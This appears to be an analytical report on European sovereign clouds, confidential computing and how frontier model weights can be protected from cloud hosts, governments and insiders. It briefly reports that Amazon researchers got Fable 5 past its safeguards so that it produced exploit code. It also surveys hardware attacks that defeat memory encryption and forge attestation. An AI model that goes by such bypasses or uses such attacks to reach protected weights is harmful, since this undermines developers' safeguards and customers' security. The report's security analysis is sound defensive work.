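Confidential computing hides memory from the hypervisor in case the hypervisor is hostile. AWS instead designed the hypervisor and hardware of its Nitro System to leave out any function that would let its staff look inside a customer's machine.

*Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), an NCC Group review commissioned by AWS, describes how the Nitro System works. Dedicated cards handle control, storage and networking, a security chip protects the server's firmware, and a deliberately small hypervisor isolates customers from one another. AWS's operators cannot log in to a server. They can only send it commands from a fixed set, none of which returns customer content, and the design has no emergency procedure for bypassing these limits. Each command requires a short-lived credential and is logged, and quotas limit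 how many machines one operator can affect. A malicious operator could therefore do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

Confidential computing and Nitro differ mainly in who attests to the state of the machine. With confidential computing, Intel, AMD or NVIDIA signs a statement about a server that somebody else runs. With Nitro, AWS signs the attestation itself, and it also designs the hardware, writes the hypervisor, signs the updates and owns the data center. Nitro therefore protects customers far better against AWS's employees than against AWS as a company.

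Between late 2022 and early 2023, Redford and Kuan reviewed seven claims, including that no employee can log in to a server, that administrative commands cannot reach customer content, and that every use of them is recorded. They found that the design supported all seven.

They reached this conclusion by interviewing senior Nitro engineers and reading AWS's documents. They did not test the system or examine in depth how AWS had built its components. The review excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and their software, and physical security. Redford and Kuan say they cannot confirm that AWS's information was accurate or that the real servers match the design. The review is good evidence that AWS had thought carefully about malicious employees, but weak evidence about any particular server.

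It also offers no assurance about later changes to the system or to AWS's policy, whether AWS chooses to make them or is forced to. This leaves out the case European customers fear most. Redford and Kuan concluded that even a malicious Nitro developer could not slip an unauthorised function into the system. But a function that AWS's management had authorised, willingly or under a secret order, would go through the normal process with the proper signatures.

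AWS has since produced stronger evidence about one part of the hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to customers' memory. AWS has used formal verification, a mathematical proof about code, to show that this component prevents anyone from reading or changing a virtual machine's private data without authorisation. Unlike a test, a proof covers every possible sequence of events within its scope.

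The scope is still narrow. The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and compiler work correctly. The component is available only on servers with Graviton5, AWS's own general-purpose processor, and Saidi makes no claim about AI accelerators. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the source code and the proofs. Even then, customers would need to confirm that their server runs the code they had inspected, and at present AWS would have to vouch for that.

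### Who remains inside the trust boundary

A developer that uses confidential computing with its own external keys can exclude the provider's remote administrators, in principle, and most of the provider's software. Several other parties remain inside the trust boundary for reading the weights:

- The chip makers design the protection and hold the keys that make attestation credible. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a European ministry that adopts confidential computing to escape an American cloud company still relies on other American companies.
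- Whoever signs the firmware, usually the chip maker, can weaken the protection with an update that passes every check. Attestation reports the firmware's version, but customers can seldom inspect what that version does.
- The attestation service decides whether signatures and versions are acceptable. If the developer uses one that the cloud provider runs, the provider is back inside the boundary. A developer can run its own, though it still needs the chip makers' certificates and their lists of compromised chips.
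- Anyone with physical access to the server may be able to get around the protection, including technicians and people who handle its parts before delivery.

The developer also depends on the chip makers' competence. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack in which a malicious hypervisor can read and change the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines, or forge their attestation. *SKYFALL* describes another software-only attack on AMD processors, which extracts data from protected virtual machines. Both attacks require control of the host, which a cloud provider always has. Chip makers can often repair such flaws with new firmware, and a developer's key system can then refuse any machine still running the old version. Until the fix arrives, the provider is inside the trust boundary, and the developer may not know it.

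### Physical attacks on protected memory

Firmware updates help much less against attacks on the server's memory hardware, and researchers published several such attacks in 2025 and 2026. In September 2025 a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham announced Battering RAM, which extracts secrets from servers protected by Intel's and AMD's technology. According to KU Leuven, the attack device costs less than €50 and leaves no trace. It works only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

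Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University followed with TEE.fail in October. The attack uses equipment that costs less than $1,000 and works against DDR5, the memory in current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted the keys that sign attestation statements. With those keys, they could also undermine NVIDIA's confidential mode and run AI workloads without any of the attested protections.

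*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) describes a small, cheap device that someone can install in minutes. It can interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers that use DDR5 memory, and it can also forge attestation on the Intel servers.

For model weights, forged attestation is a worse problem than a leak from one server, because a developer's key system releases the decryption key to any machine that presents a convincing attestation. If the system accepts any genuine chip of an approved type, an attacker needs to break only one such chip, perhaps in a private laboratory, to forge attestations for an unprotected machine. The attacker would still have to get the request to the key system and obtain the encrypted weights. That would be difficult for an outsider, but the cloud provider already stores the encrypted weights and carries the traffic.

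The attacks in these studies require physical access to the server and, typically, control of its software. A cloud provider has both, while few burglars would. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers thought rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians and law enforcement could carry out such attacks, as could anyone who tampered with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

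The chip makers mostly replied that their products were not designed to withstand such physical attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) places them outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls another physical attack out of scope but lists firmware fixes released in December 2025. The policy therefore seems to depend partly on whether a fix is practical.

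Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that such products are supposed to protect against physical access. Companies buy confidential computing largely to avoid trusting the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the servers. Customers who read only the general promise would reasonably expect protection from those technicians, though the chip makers can fairly answer that they published the limits in advance. The attacks also support Strubel's doubts about the reliability of confidential computing.

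According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing the weakness behind Battering RAM and TEE.fail requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted this type of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for more secure hardware is not realistic in 2026, and proposes instead that an organisation endorse the machines it is responsible for.

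The same paper observes that machines in tightly guarded places, such as a cloud provider's data centres, are harder to attack physically. The guards in a rented data centre keep strangers out, but they work for the provider, so the developer relies on the provider's word about who opened the server. European rules on local staff and ownership at least determine who can work there and which country's courts can punish them. To keep the provider's technicians outside the trust boundary as well, a developer needs some control over the room, such as a locked enclosure with the developer's own guards and cameras.

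## Protection against a foreign shutdown

Encryption and a guarded room protect secrecy but not continuity, the ability of a service to keep running even if a foreign company or government wants it to stop. A provider that cannot read a customer's data can usually still close the customer's account.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, after press reports about how the ministry was using its cloud. Microsoft said it had never accessed the ministry's content and had relied on its own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages (Microsoft, 2025). The ministry had used storage in the Netherlands, but a provider that controls an account can disable it even if the data is stored in Europe. Microsoft presented the cut as its own decision, so a provider may also end service without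 an order from a foreign government.

### The International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Such sanctions freeze a person's property and generally forbid Americans to do business with them. *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press article published in May, cited court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

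Microsoft disputes part of this account. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", and had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. It did not say who had disconnected him. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told British MPs in February 2026 that the court had made the decision. When an MP said Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction, Milward answered "We did", then added that the court can switch its own users on and off.

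The two sides disagree about who disabled the account, but both versions are consistent with the claim that Microsoft kept serving the court as an organisation while one official lost access. If Milward is right, the court cut off its own prosecutor in response to an American sanction, and a cloud that could run without its American supplier would not have prevented that.

More sanctions followed in 2025 against eight judges and two deputy prosecutors, according to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*. The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026) describes the effects on the judges. In October 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source suite developed for German public bodies. The University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025) describes this as a notable departure from American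 technology.

On 9 October 2026 the United States put the whole International Criminal Court under sanctions. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they would cripple the court's ability to operate. But the Treasury issued four licences the same day. One allows, for 180 days, until early April 2027, the activities needed to keep the court running. Another, General License 14, covers telecommunications and enterprise software, according to the Treasury notice quoted in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作* (2026), citing a Dutch newspaper, reports that this licence has no end date and lets American companies go on supplying and maintaining the court's software. The court's use of American software therefore depends on a licence that Washington can withdraw.

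Some suppliers may have left before the licences appeared. In September, *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), in the Russian trade publication CNews, reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had given up its contracts with the court. *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reported that Microsoft had also stopped working with the court. Neither report has been confirmed elsewhere, and it is unclear whether Microsoft serves the court today.

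If the report about ProcoliX is accurate, European ownership does not fully protect customers against a foreign shutdown. A Dutch provider has no American parent to obey, but it may buy American software, need a bank that deals in dollars, or fear being sanctioned itself. It may therefore decide that serving a customer is not worth the risk.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Sanctions forbid companies from serving a named customer. Export controls can forbid them from supplying a product to any foreigner, as the United States did with two AI models in June 2026.

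Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend any foreign national's access to both, inside or outside the United States, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld confirmed the order's scope from a copy of the Commerce Department's letter.

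Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested less capable models and found that they could do the same (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

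Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). The permission covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. According to Axios (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), the withdrawal had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers got the model back the next day (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored its own services first and said that access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible.

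The order's legal basis was doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which implies that it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of Congress asked what the criteria were for restoring access and who would decide. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official told a House committee that the order had gone through no review by other agencies and needed none. None of these objections kept the models running, and negotiation eventually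 restored access.

*EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, by the law firm William Fry, notes that European users had no notice or recourse. The European Commission saw the episode as vindicating the Cloud and AI Development Act, which it had proposed nine days earlier. The Act's second level is partly meant to prevent such disruption.

A sovereign cloud alone would not have kept Fable 5 available. The order bound Anthropic, which decides who may use its model on any cloud. A copy in Brandenburg or at S3NS would have kept working only if the host could run it without Anthropic's consent. The host might then have broken American law itself, since the order also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

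### How long the remedies would last

Suppliers of European sovereign clouds do not say how long their clouds could safely run without security updates after a cut-off. Attackers exploit newly published vulnerabilities quickly, so a cloud connected to the internet could probably run safely for only weeks rather than years.

| Remedy | Time without the supplier's security updates | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
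| AWS's European cloud, disconnected | No stated period | Several hours without AWS's global network, in AWS's own exercise |
| S3NS, using software it already has | No stated period | Short delays to updates every day; no public trial of a long cut-off |
| Source code in escrow | Indefinite if European engineers can maintain the code | No public trial |
| Migration to another supplier | Indefinite, because the new supplier provides updates | Real moves, some of which have taken years |

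AWS says that its European Sovereign Cloud has no critical dependencies on infrastructure outside the EU. European companies supply its network connections, and it has its own security operations centre. AWS's exercise in October 2026 lasted only hours, so it did not test a prolonged loss of updates. European staff could use their emergency copy of the source code to write their own fixes, but they would have to maintain software developed by much larger teams elsewhere.

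Amazon, the owner, also cooperated in the exercise. In a real dispute, cutting the network link would block commands sent from Seattle to the machines, but Amazon could still instruct the German company's directors to shut the cloud down. The directors would then have to decide whether German law allowed them to refuse.

Microsoft offers Azure Local, a version of its cloud that customers can run on their own premises. Milward told the MPs that it can run disconnected "over a period of time" for certain types of work, but did not say how long.

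S3NS already runs its service without Google's staff, and because it quarantines updates, its software is always slightly older than Google's. A long cut-off would be much harder to manage. After a month, S3NS would be more than 400,000 component updates behind. Only some of those would fix security holes, but attackers can find such holes by studying the fixes that Google would still be releasing to its other customers. S3NS would also need replacement machines, and American export controls could cover those too.

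Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised in a blog post that the company would contest in court any government order to suspend Microsoft's European cloud operations. If Microsoft were losing, it would give European partners access to code stored in Switzerland, Fortune reports. This arrangement resembles escrow, in which a third party holds something and releases it if an agreed event happens.

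In theory, giving the partners the source code would work for longer than any other arrangement that keeps the same software, because they could go on repairing it themselves. But they would also have to compile the code, learn how it works and run it on machines that may accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Microsoft's promise also makes the release depend on a lawsuit that could take months, whereas Anthropic had to comply with the June order the same evening. If the US government imposed similar controls on cloud software, releasing the code from Switzerland might count as a forbidden re-export. Partners who already had the code and had practised building the service from it would be in a much stronger position.

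Only migration ends the dependence on the original supplier, but it has to begin well before the cut-off. More than five years passed between the government's promise to move the Health Data Hub and the choice of a new host. The ICC's move to openDesk replaces office software, which is easier to swap than a large data platform. If ProcoliX did leave, though, the court would also need suppliers willing to accept the risk of sanctions.

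### The developer's ability to revoke a model

A host that no foreign party can switch off is close to ideal for a ministry, but it can cause the developer of a frontier model to lose control of the weights. After releasing a model, the developer may need to withdraw it, repair its safeguards or confirm that a former host has deleted it. A host built to keep running through a foreign shutdown can make each of these impossible.

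Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it controlled access to every copy. The American government could use that control by ordering Anthropic to withdraw the model. A technical means of stopping a model works the same way whether the developer has found a serious danger or is obeying a government it disagrees with. A European customer would want the first kind of withdrawal to succeed and the second to fail, but an encryption key cannot allow one and block the other.

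Repairing safeguards also requires a working connection. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. A disconnected host would have kept using the old classifier. Anthropic also keeps customer data for 30 days to find and study attempts to get around the safeguards. A host that sent nothing abroad would give its customers more privacy, but Anthropic could not see how they used the model.

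A hostile host could go further and remove the classifiers. Some of Fable 5's safeguards come from its training and would remain. But because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, the host might get a model close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to partners it trusted.

Deletion is the hardest to confirm because attestation cannot prove that no other copy of the weights exists. If the developer alone holds the decryption key, it can make every encrypted copy useless by destroying the key. But to keep the service running without the developer's permission, the host needs a key of its own to restart the model, and the developer then cannot revoke access by destroying the key it holds.

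A time-limited key would be a partial compromise. The developer could permit a host to use the weights for 30 days and renew that permission daily as long as there was no problem. Software checked by attestation would erase the key when the permission expired, using a clock that the host could not turn back. Customers would not have noticed an 18-day suspension like the one in June. But if the developer discovered a real danger, the host could keep the model running for up to 30 days. A longer period would protect customers better but leave a dangerous model in use for longer. A government could also order the developer not to offer such keys.

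Alternatively, an independent trustee could hold a spare key and release it only if the developer stopped the service under foreign pressure. The trustee would have to judge the developer's motives, perhaps on secret evidence, and would itself be subject to some country's courts. It would also be inside the trust boundary, since a bribed trustee could help the host steal the weights.

Many customers could avoid the conflict by keeping an open-weight model as a backup. If they download it and run it on machines they control, its developer cannot switch it off remotely. The backup may be less capable than the frontier model they have lost, but the frontier developer does not have to give anyone a copy of its weights that it cannot revoke.

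## What carries over to frontier model weights

An open-weight model needs no protection from its host, because anyone can already download it. A closed frontier model does need protection, and Europe's sovereign clouds are the closest thing to a precedent for providing it. The argument from that precedent has three premises:

1. Hyperscalers have accepted real exclusion from systems they built.
2. The powers they gave up include those that matter for model weights.
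3. The arrangements work on the hardware, and at the scale, that frontier models need.

The evidence gets weaker as the list goes on.

### What the hyperscalers have conceded

S3NS is the best evidence that a hyperscaler will accept exclusion, because Google's staff cannot reach S3NS's machines. *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026) puts Google's stake in the company at about 20 per cent and reports that S3NS's managers say they would reject an American request for data. AWS accepted a similar position in China, where two local companies run its regions. The AWS cloud in Brandenburg is weaker evidence because Amazon still owns it.

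In each case the hyperscaler gave up access to the machines, or shared it with a separate staff, but kept writing the software. Commercial pressure also works against careful inspection of that software. New Google services used to reach S3NS's customers about six months after Google delivered them. Cyprien Falque, the chief executive of S3NS, now expects a faster procedure agreed with ANSSI to cut the delay to about a month. Customers will welcome this, but S3NS and ANSSI will have less time to examine each service.

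State rules also backed the two strongest concessions: China's limits on foreign cloud operators, and the ownership limits that ANSSI added to SecNumCloud in the year Google and Thales set up S3NS. A developer has no such rule to rely on and can bargain only with its spending. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power* reports that high-end chips are scarce enough that AI developers have begun renting computing power from one another, and cites a May 2026 deal between Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Anthropic. A developer that has to rent from a rival can't easily leave a supplier over security terms.

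So the hyperscalers have accepted exclusion, but mostly where they would otherwise have lost a market.

### One terabyte in four places

Suppose an American developer has a model with one trillion parameters and stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights file is about one terabyte. To answer users, one or more servers must hold the whole file in their processors' memory in readable form.

AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in US East (N. Virginia)* (2025) gives the network speed of a current AI server as up to 3.2 terabits per second. At that speed, a terabyte reaches another machine in the same data centre in 2.5 seconds. Limits on data leaving the building don't slow this transfer, and a technician could then carry the copy out on a disk.

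The developer could serve the model from an ordinary AWS region, from the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, or from a European company that runs licensed software, as S3NS does. It could also run servers in confidential mode and keep the decryption key in its own system, which releases the key only to machines that pass attestation. The table shows who would hold each of the provider's four powers under each option, and how the option might affect an attempt to steal the weights.

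| | Ordinary AWS region | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS-type operator | Confidential computing, developer's keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | AWS, if Nitro fails or AWS changes it | The same, through staff in the EU | The operator's administrators | The chip makers, or a host that breaks the protection |
| Compelled disclosure | American authorities, through AWS | American and German authorities | The operator's government, and states with a hold over its parent | The host has only ciphertext to hand over |
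| Alteration | AWS writes and installs changes | AWS writes changes; staff in the EU install them | The hyperscaler writes most changes; the operator can refuse them | A change to the checked software blocks the key; chip firmware remains a risk |
| Interruption | AWS | AWS | The operator at once; the hyperscaler by withholding updates | The host, or the developer by withholding the key |
| Theft by a local insider | Hard if Nitro works | Hard if Nitro works, with fewer people to corrupt | Easier, since administrators may have access | Needs a physical attack or an unrepaired flaw |
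| Theft by a hostile state | Can recruit or break in across a global company | Must reach a smaller staff and a separate network | Faces a small staff, but also a small security team | Can pair a bribed technician with a physical attack |

Moving the weights to Brandenburg or to a European operator mainly changes which people can misuse them. AWS's Nitro system is meant to keep out even local staff, and AWS says the sovereign cloud is its first region with only Nitro-based servers. But customers can also rent Nitro servers in ordinary regions, so they don't need a sovereign cloud to get this protection.

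Confidential computing is the only one of the four arrangements that largely prevents both reading and alteration by the host. It comes from chip makers rather than from ministries' negotiations with cloud companies. A state that can bribe a technician can probably also obtain one of the cheap devices that defeat it, so none of the four would be enough on its own against a capable state.

The obvious answer is to combine a European operator's control of the building with confidential computing, which protects data in memory, but in mid-2026 the sovereign clouds offered little help with this. AWS's *How Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2) differs* lists features missing from the European Sovereign Cloud, including AMD's SEV-SNP, AWS's own isolated compartments (Nitro Enclaves) and NitroTPM, which records the software a machine has started. Without these, a developer's key system can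 check very little before releasing a key. A developer that moved from an ordinary AWS region to the Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg would therefore gain more separation from AWS's Seattle headquarters but lose technical means of excluding AWS. At S3NS, protected virtual machines were still awaiting qualification in March 2026, according to Patience.

The premise about powers is therefore half true, because European customers have obtained real limits on reading and compelled disclosure but much weaker limits on alteration, the power a patient weight thief would want most.

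### An American developer with a European host

A French ministry that moves from Google's ordinary cloud to S3NS largely removes Google's staff and the American government from its trust boundary. The move adds Thales to that boundary, but the French state was already inside it.

An American developer benefits less from the same move to S3NS. Google's staff can no longer read the developer's weights, but the developer must now trust S3NS's administrators and the French state, which can give S3NS orders. The American government can still serve an order on the developer directly. The developer also still has to trust Google to some extent, because Google writes the software.

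France is unlikely to steal American weights, and nothing suggests that it plans to. But its public investment bank has invested in Mistral, the Paris AI company. A developer that excluded Google because Google trains rival models would have to consider whether a host government with a stake in another rival raises the same concern.

The exchange could still be worthwhile for a developer that fears its American host more than it fears anyone in France. It is better for a French developer such as Mistral, because the French government already has power over it and a host like S3NS would add only one party.

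### Which models run in sovereign clouds

European sovereign clouds have so far offered mostly open-weight models. In September 2026 AWS added Google's Gemma 4, the first open-weight family in its European cloud, according to *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* (최, 2026). The largest version has 31 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of the trillion in the example, and all requests stay in the Brandenburg region. In *Sovereignty without compromise*, Amazon had also promised open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI, as well as its own Nova 2 Lite. Fröhlich and Söldner note in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that AWS had previously offered this range of models only in its ordinary regions.

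In March 2026, S3NS customers could install open models on rented GPUs. A managed service for running models, also limited to open models, was due in the second half of the year.

Leading closed models have been deployed at other kinds of isolated sites. In November 2025 AWS opened Bedrock in one of its regions for secret American government work, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 among the launch models. On 2 December 2026, Amazon and Anthropic announced that Claude would run in customers' own data centres through AWS AI Factories. The customer supplies space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines. OpenAI's models are coming to the same product, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

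| Where | Models | Weights | Who runs the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Gemma 4 | Open | AWS's German companies |
| S3NS | Open models that customers install | Open | S3NS |
| Microsoft's Azure Local, disconnected | Mistral Medium 3.5 and OCR 4 | Medium open, OCR closed | The customer |
| AWS region for secret American work | Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 at launch | Closed | AWS |
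| AWS AI Factories | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku; Claude Fable in some places | Closed | AWS, in the customer's building |

AI Factories are the most informative case for weights. Customers want them to protect their prompts, but they also put extremely valuable model weights in buildings where neither Anthropic nor AWS employs the guards. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) names three interested organisations: Akbank, a Turkish bank; Forlex, a Brazilian legal technology company; and Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company. A customer can also share a site with chosen partners, such as the agencies in a national AI programme, in which case a foreign government may control the building.

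Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that Fable, Anthropic's most capable line for general use, will be available only in a limited number of regions. Concern about theft would be a sensible reason for that limit, but American export controls could also explain it.

*Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares what AWS and Anthropic have announced with what a customer would need to know. The customer and AWS agree on the nationality and security clearance of the operating staff. The site stays connected to the AWS services the customer already uses, and neither company describes a way of running it offline. Cornelißen found nothing about who owns the weights and no independent audit of the protection, and concludes that AWS and Anthropic still control access to the model. This is a complaint from the customer's side, but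 Anthropic would presumably regard that control as the purpose of the design, since a customer that had it could copy the model.

Who holds the encryption key is unclear. According to AWS's Bedrock documentation, in an ordinary region the developer delivers the model to AWS, which copies it into an account that the Bedrock team owns and the developer cannot enter. This keeps the developer away from customers' prompts but leaves the weights in AWS's custody. Since the service has to start new machines whenever demand rises, AWS's systems can probably obtain the key without asking the developer each time. For European customers, "exclusion" often means keeping the model's developer out, which requires the developer to trust the host with the weights.

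### When the provider is also the developer

Google owns the weights of Gemini, its closed model. In an ordinary Google region it also owns the machines and the software, so there is no outside provider to exclude. If Gemini ran on S3NS, Google would be both the owner of the weights and the supplier that the French rules keep out. According to Patience, Gemini will come to S3NS at some point, but no date is public.

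The rules would make it awkward to deliver Gemini's weights to S3NS. An encrypted weights file looks like random numbers, so S3NS could not check its contents in quarantine. If Google handed over the key, S3NS's administrators could copy Gemini. If Google kept the key and approved each use, it could stop the service by refusing, and S3NS would lose the operating autonomy required under SecNumCloud.

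One solution is a key system inside S3NS that Google helps to set up but cannot access afterwards. The system would release the key only to machines in confidential mode running software that both companies had approved. If the hardware worked, neither company's staff would handle the weights in readable form. Google could no longer revoke the model by withholding a key, but it already accepts a similar risk by selling Gemini for customers' own data centres, including sites with no outside connection.

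To offer Nova 2 Lite in its sovereign cloud, Amazon would pass the weights to its own German companies, and the German authorities would be the only new party inside the trust boundary. A hyperscaler can therefore host its own closed models in its sovereign cloud with little added risk, but an independent developer that put its models there would also have to trust the hyperscaler.

### The Microsoft and Mistral agreement

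On 21 July 2026 Microsoft and Mistral announced a deal that partly reverses their usual roles. Mistral is expanding its European data centres with thousands of NVIDIA's latest Vera Rubin GPUs, and Microsoft will pay to use part of that capacity. The companies call the agreement "multibillion-dollar" but have not published its exact value or the amount of computing involved. *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?* (Patience, 2026) compares Microsoft to an anchor tenant, whose rent helps finance a new building.

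Mistral's models also become available in Microsoft's cloud and, through Azure Local, on customers' own machines, including machines with no outside connection. In the announcement by Microsoft and Mistral (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, presents the models as an addition to the company's "sovereign cloud portfolio".

Belfiore (2026), in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*, objects that "sovereignty" has a precise definition in France and that Microsoft's agreement with Mistral does not meet ANSSI's version of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, notes that Microsoft is taking no new shares in Mistral and reads this as a careful answer to Brussels after earlier antitrust scrutiny. According to Patience, Microsoft treats Mistral as one of several options for sensitive work,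 alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "sovereign" for three different services. Mistral's own data centres have a French operator, and a large American tenant does not change who owns them. Microsoft's cloud is still American when it runs a French model. With Azure Local, customers run American software on machines they control, so there may be no outside operator. Belfiore is right that the label implies more than any French qualification supports. However, a disconnected machine in a customer's own building could expose prompts to fewer outsiders than a qualified cloud would.

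The deal is only a modest precedent for weights. Medium 3.5 is an open-weight model, so running it offline exposes nothing secret. OCR 4, which turns documents into structured text, is closed, and Mistral is letting customers run it on machines that Mistral cannot reach. Patience notes that vendors have generally limited offline use to open models, because a closed model can be copied once it is outside the cloud. Mistral has accepted that risk for a specialised document reader, whose loss would be far less damaging than that of a leading general model.

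Neither company has said whose models Microsoft will run in Mistral's buildings. If they include closed models from Microsoft or OpenAI, a French competitor will be hosting the weights of American developers.

### What developers say about their hosts

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described designs that keep the host's ordinary software outside the trust boundary. OpenAI's May 2024 essay, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, called for weights to stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, and for GPUs to prove their identity so that only authorised ones could decrypt a model. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published work on confidential inference that treats both the developer's weights and users' prompts as assets to protect. Neither document is evidence that either developer serves its main models this way.

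Their products suggest a more trusting relationship. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes two ways to buy Claude through AWS. On Bedrock, AWS operates the inference stack, the software that loads the model and produces answers. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the stack, and AWS handles logins and billing. Anthropic therefore relies on AWS to run the software that handles its weights for every copy of Claude on Bedrock.

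The most direct recent statement about conditions is in the December announcement, where Amazon says that AWS meets the security requirements Anthropic has set for running Claude in customers' buildings. *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026) adds that Amazon gives Nitro v7, the newest version of its isolation hardware, as one reason Anthropic agreed. This version extends AWS's promise of "zero operator access" to Amazon's Trainium chips and NVIDIA's GPUs.

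This is evidence that a developer can set terms for a hyperscaler, which partly answers the doubt about bargaining power. But the account comes from Amazon, and the two companies do not appear to have published the requirements. The promise concerns customers' content, and AWS as a company may still be able to reach the weights. Neither NCC Group's 2023 review of Nitro nor AWS's later mathematical proof covers this hardware.

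Anthropic also has a commercial reason to accept more hosts. Сизов points out that companies increasingly run open models on their own hardware, where they do not have to trust an AI laboratory, and that AI Factories let Claude run in data centres that could not otherwise host a closed model. Each such sale puts another copy of the weights in another building. A developer that declined on security grounds would leave those customers to the open models.

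### The limits of scale

The premise about hardware is the weakest of the three. In May 2026 AWS brought its G6 servers to the European Sovereign Cloud. The largest has eight NVIDIA L4 GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory each, for a total of 192 gigabytes (AWS, 2026). The one-terabyte model would need at least six of these servers for its weights alone, and more memory for users' conversations. The servers would have to exchange intermediate results over a network that carries at most 100 gigabits per second, which is far too slow to serve a model of this size well.

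| Server | GPUs | Total GPU memory | Servers needed to hold one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud, May 2026 | 8 L4 | 192 GB | 6 |
| S3NS, March 2026 | 8 H100 | 640 GB | 2 |
| Ordinary AWS region, July 2025 | 8 B200 | 1,440 GB | 1 |

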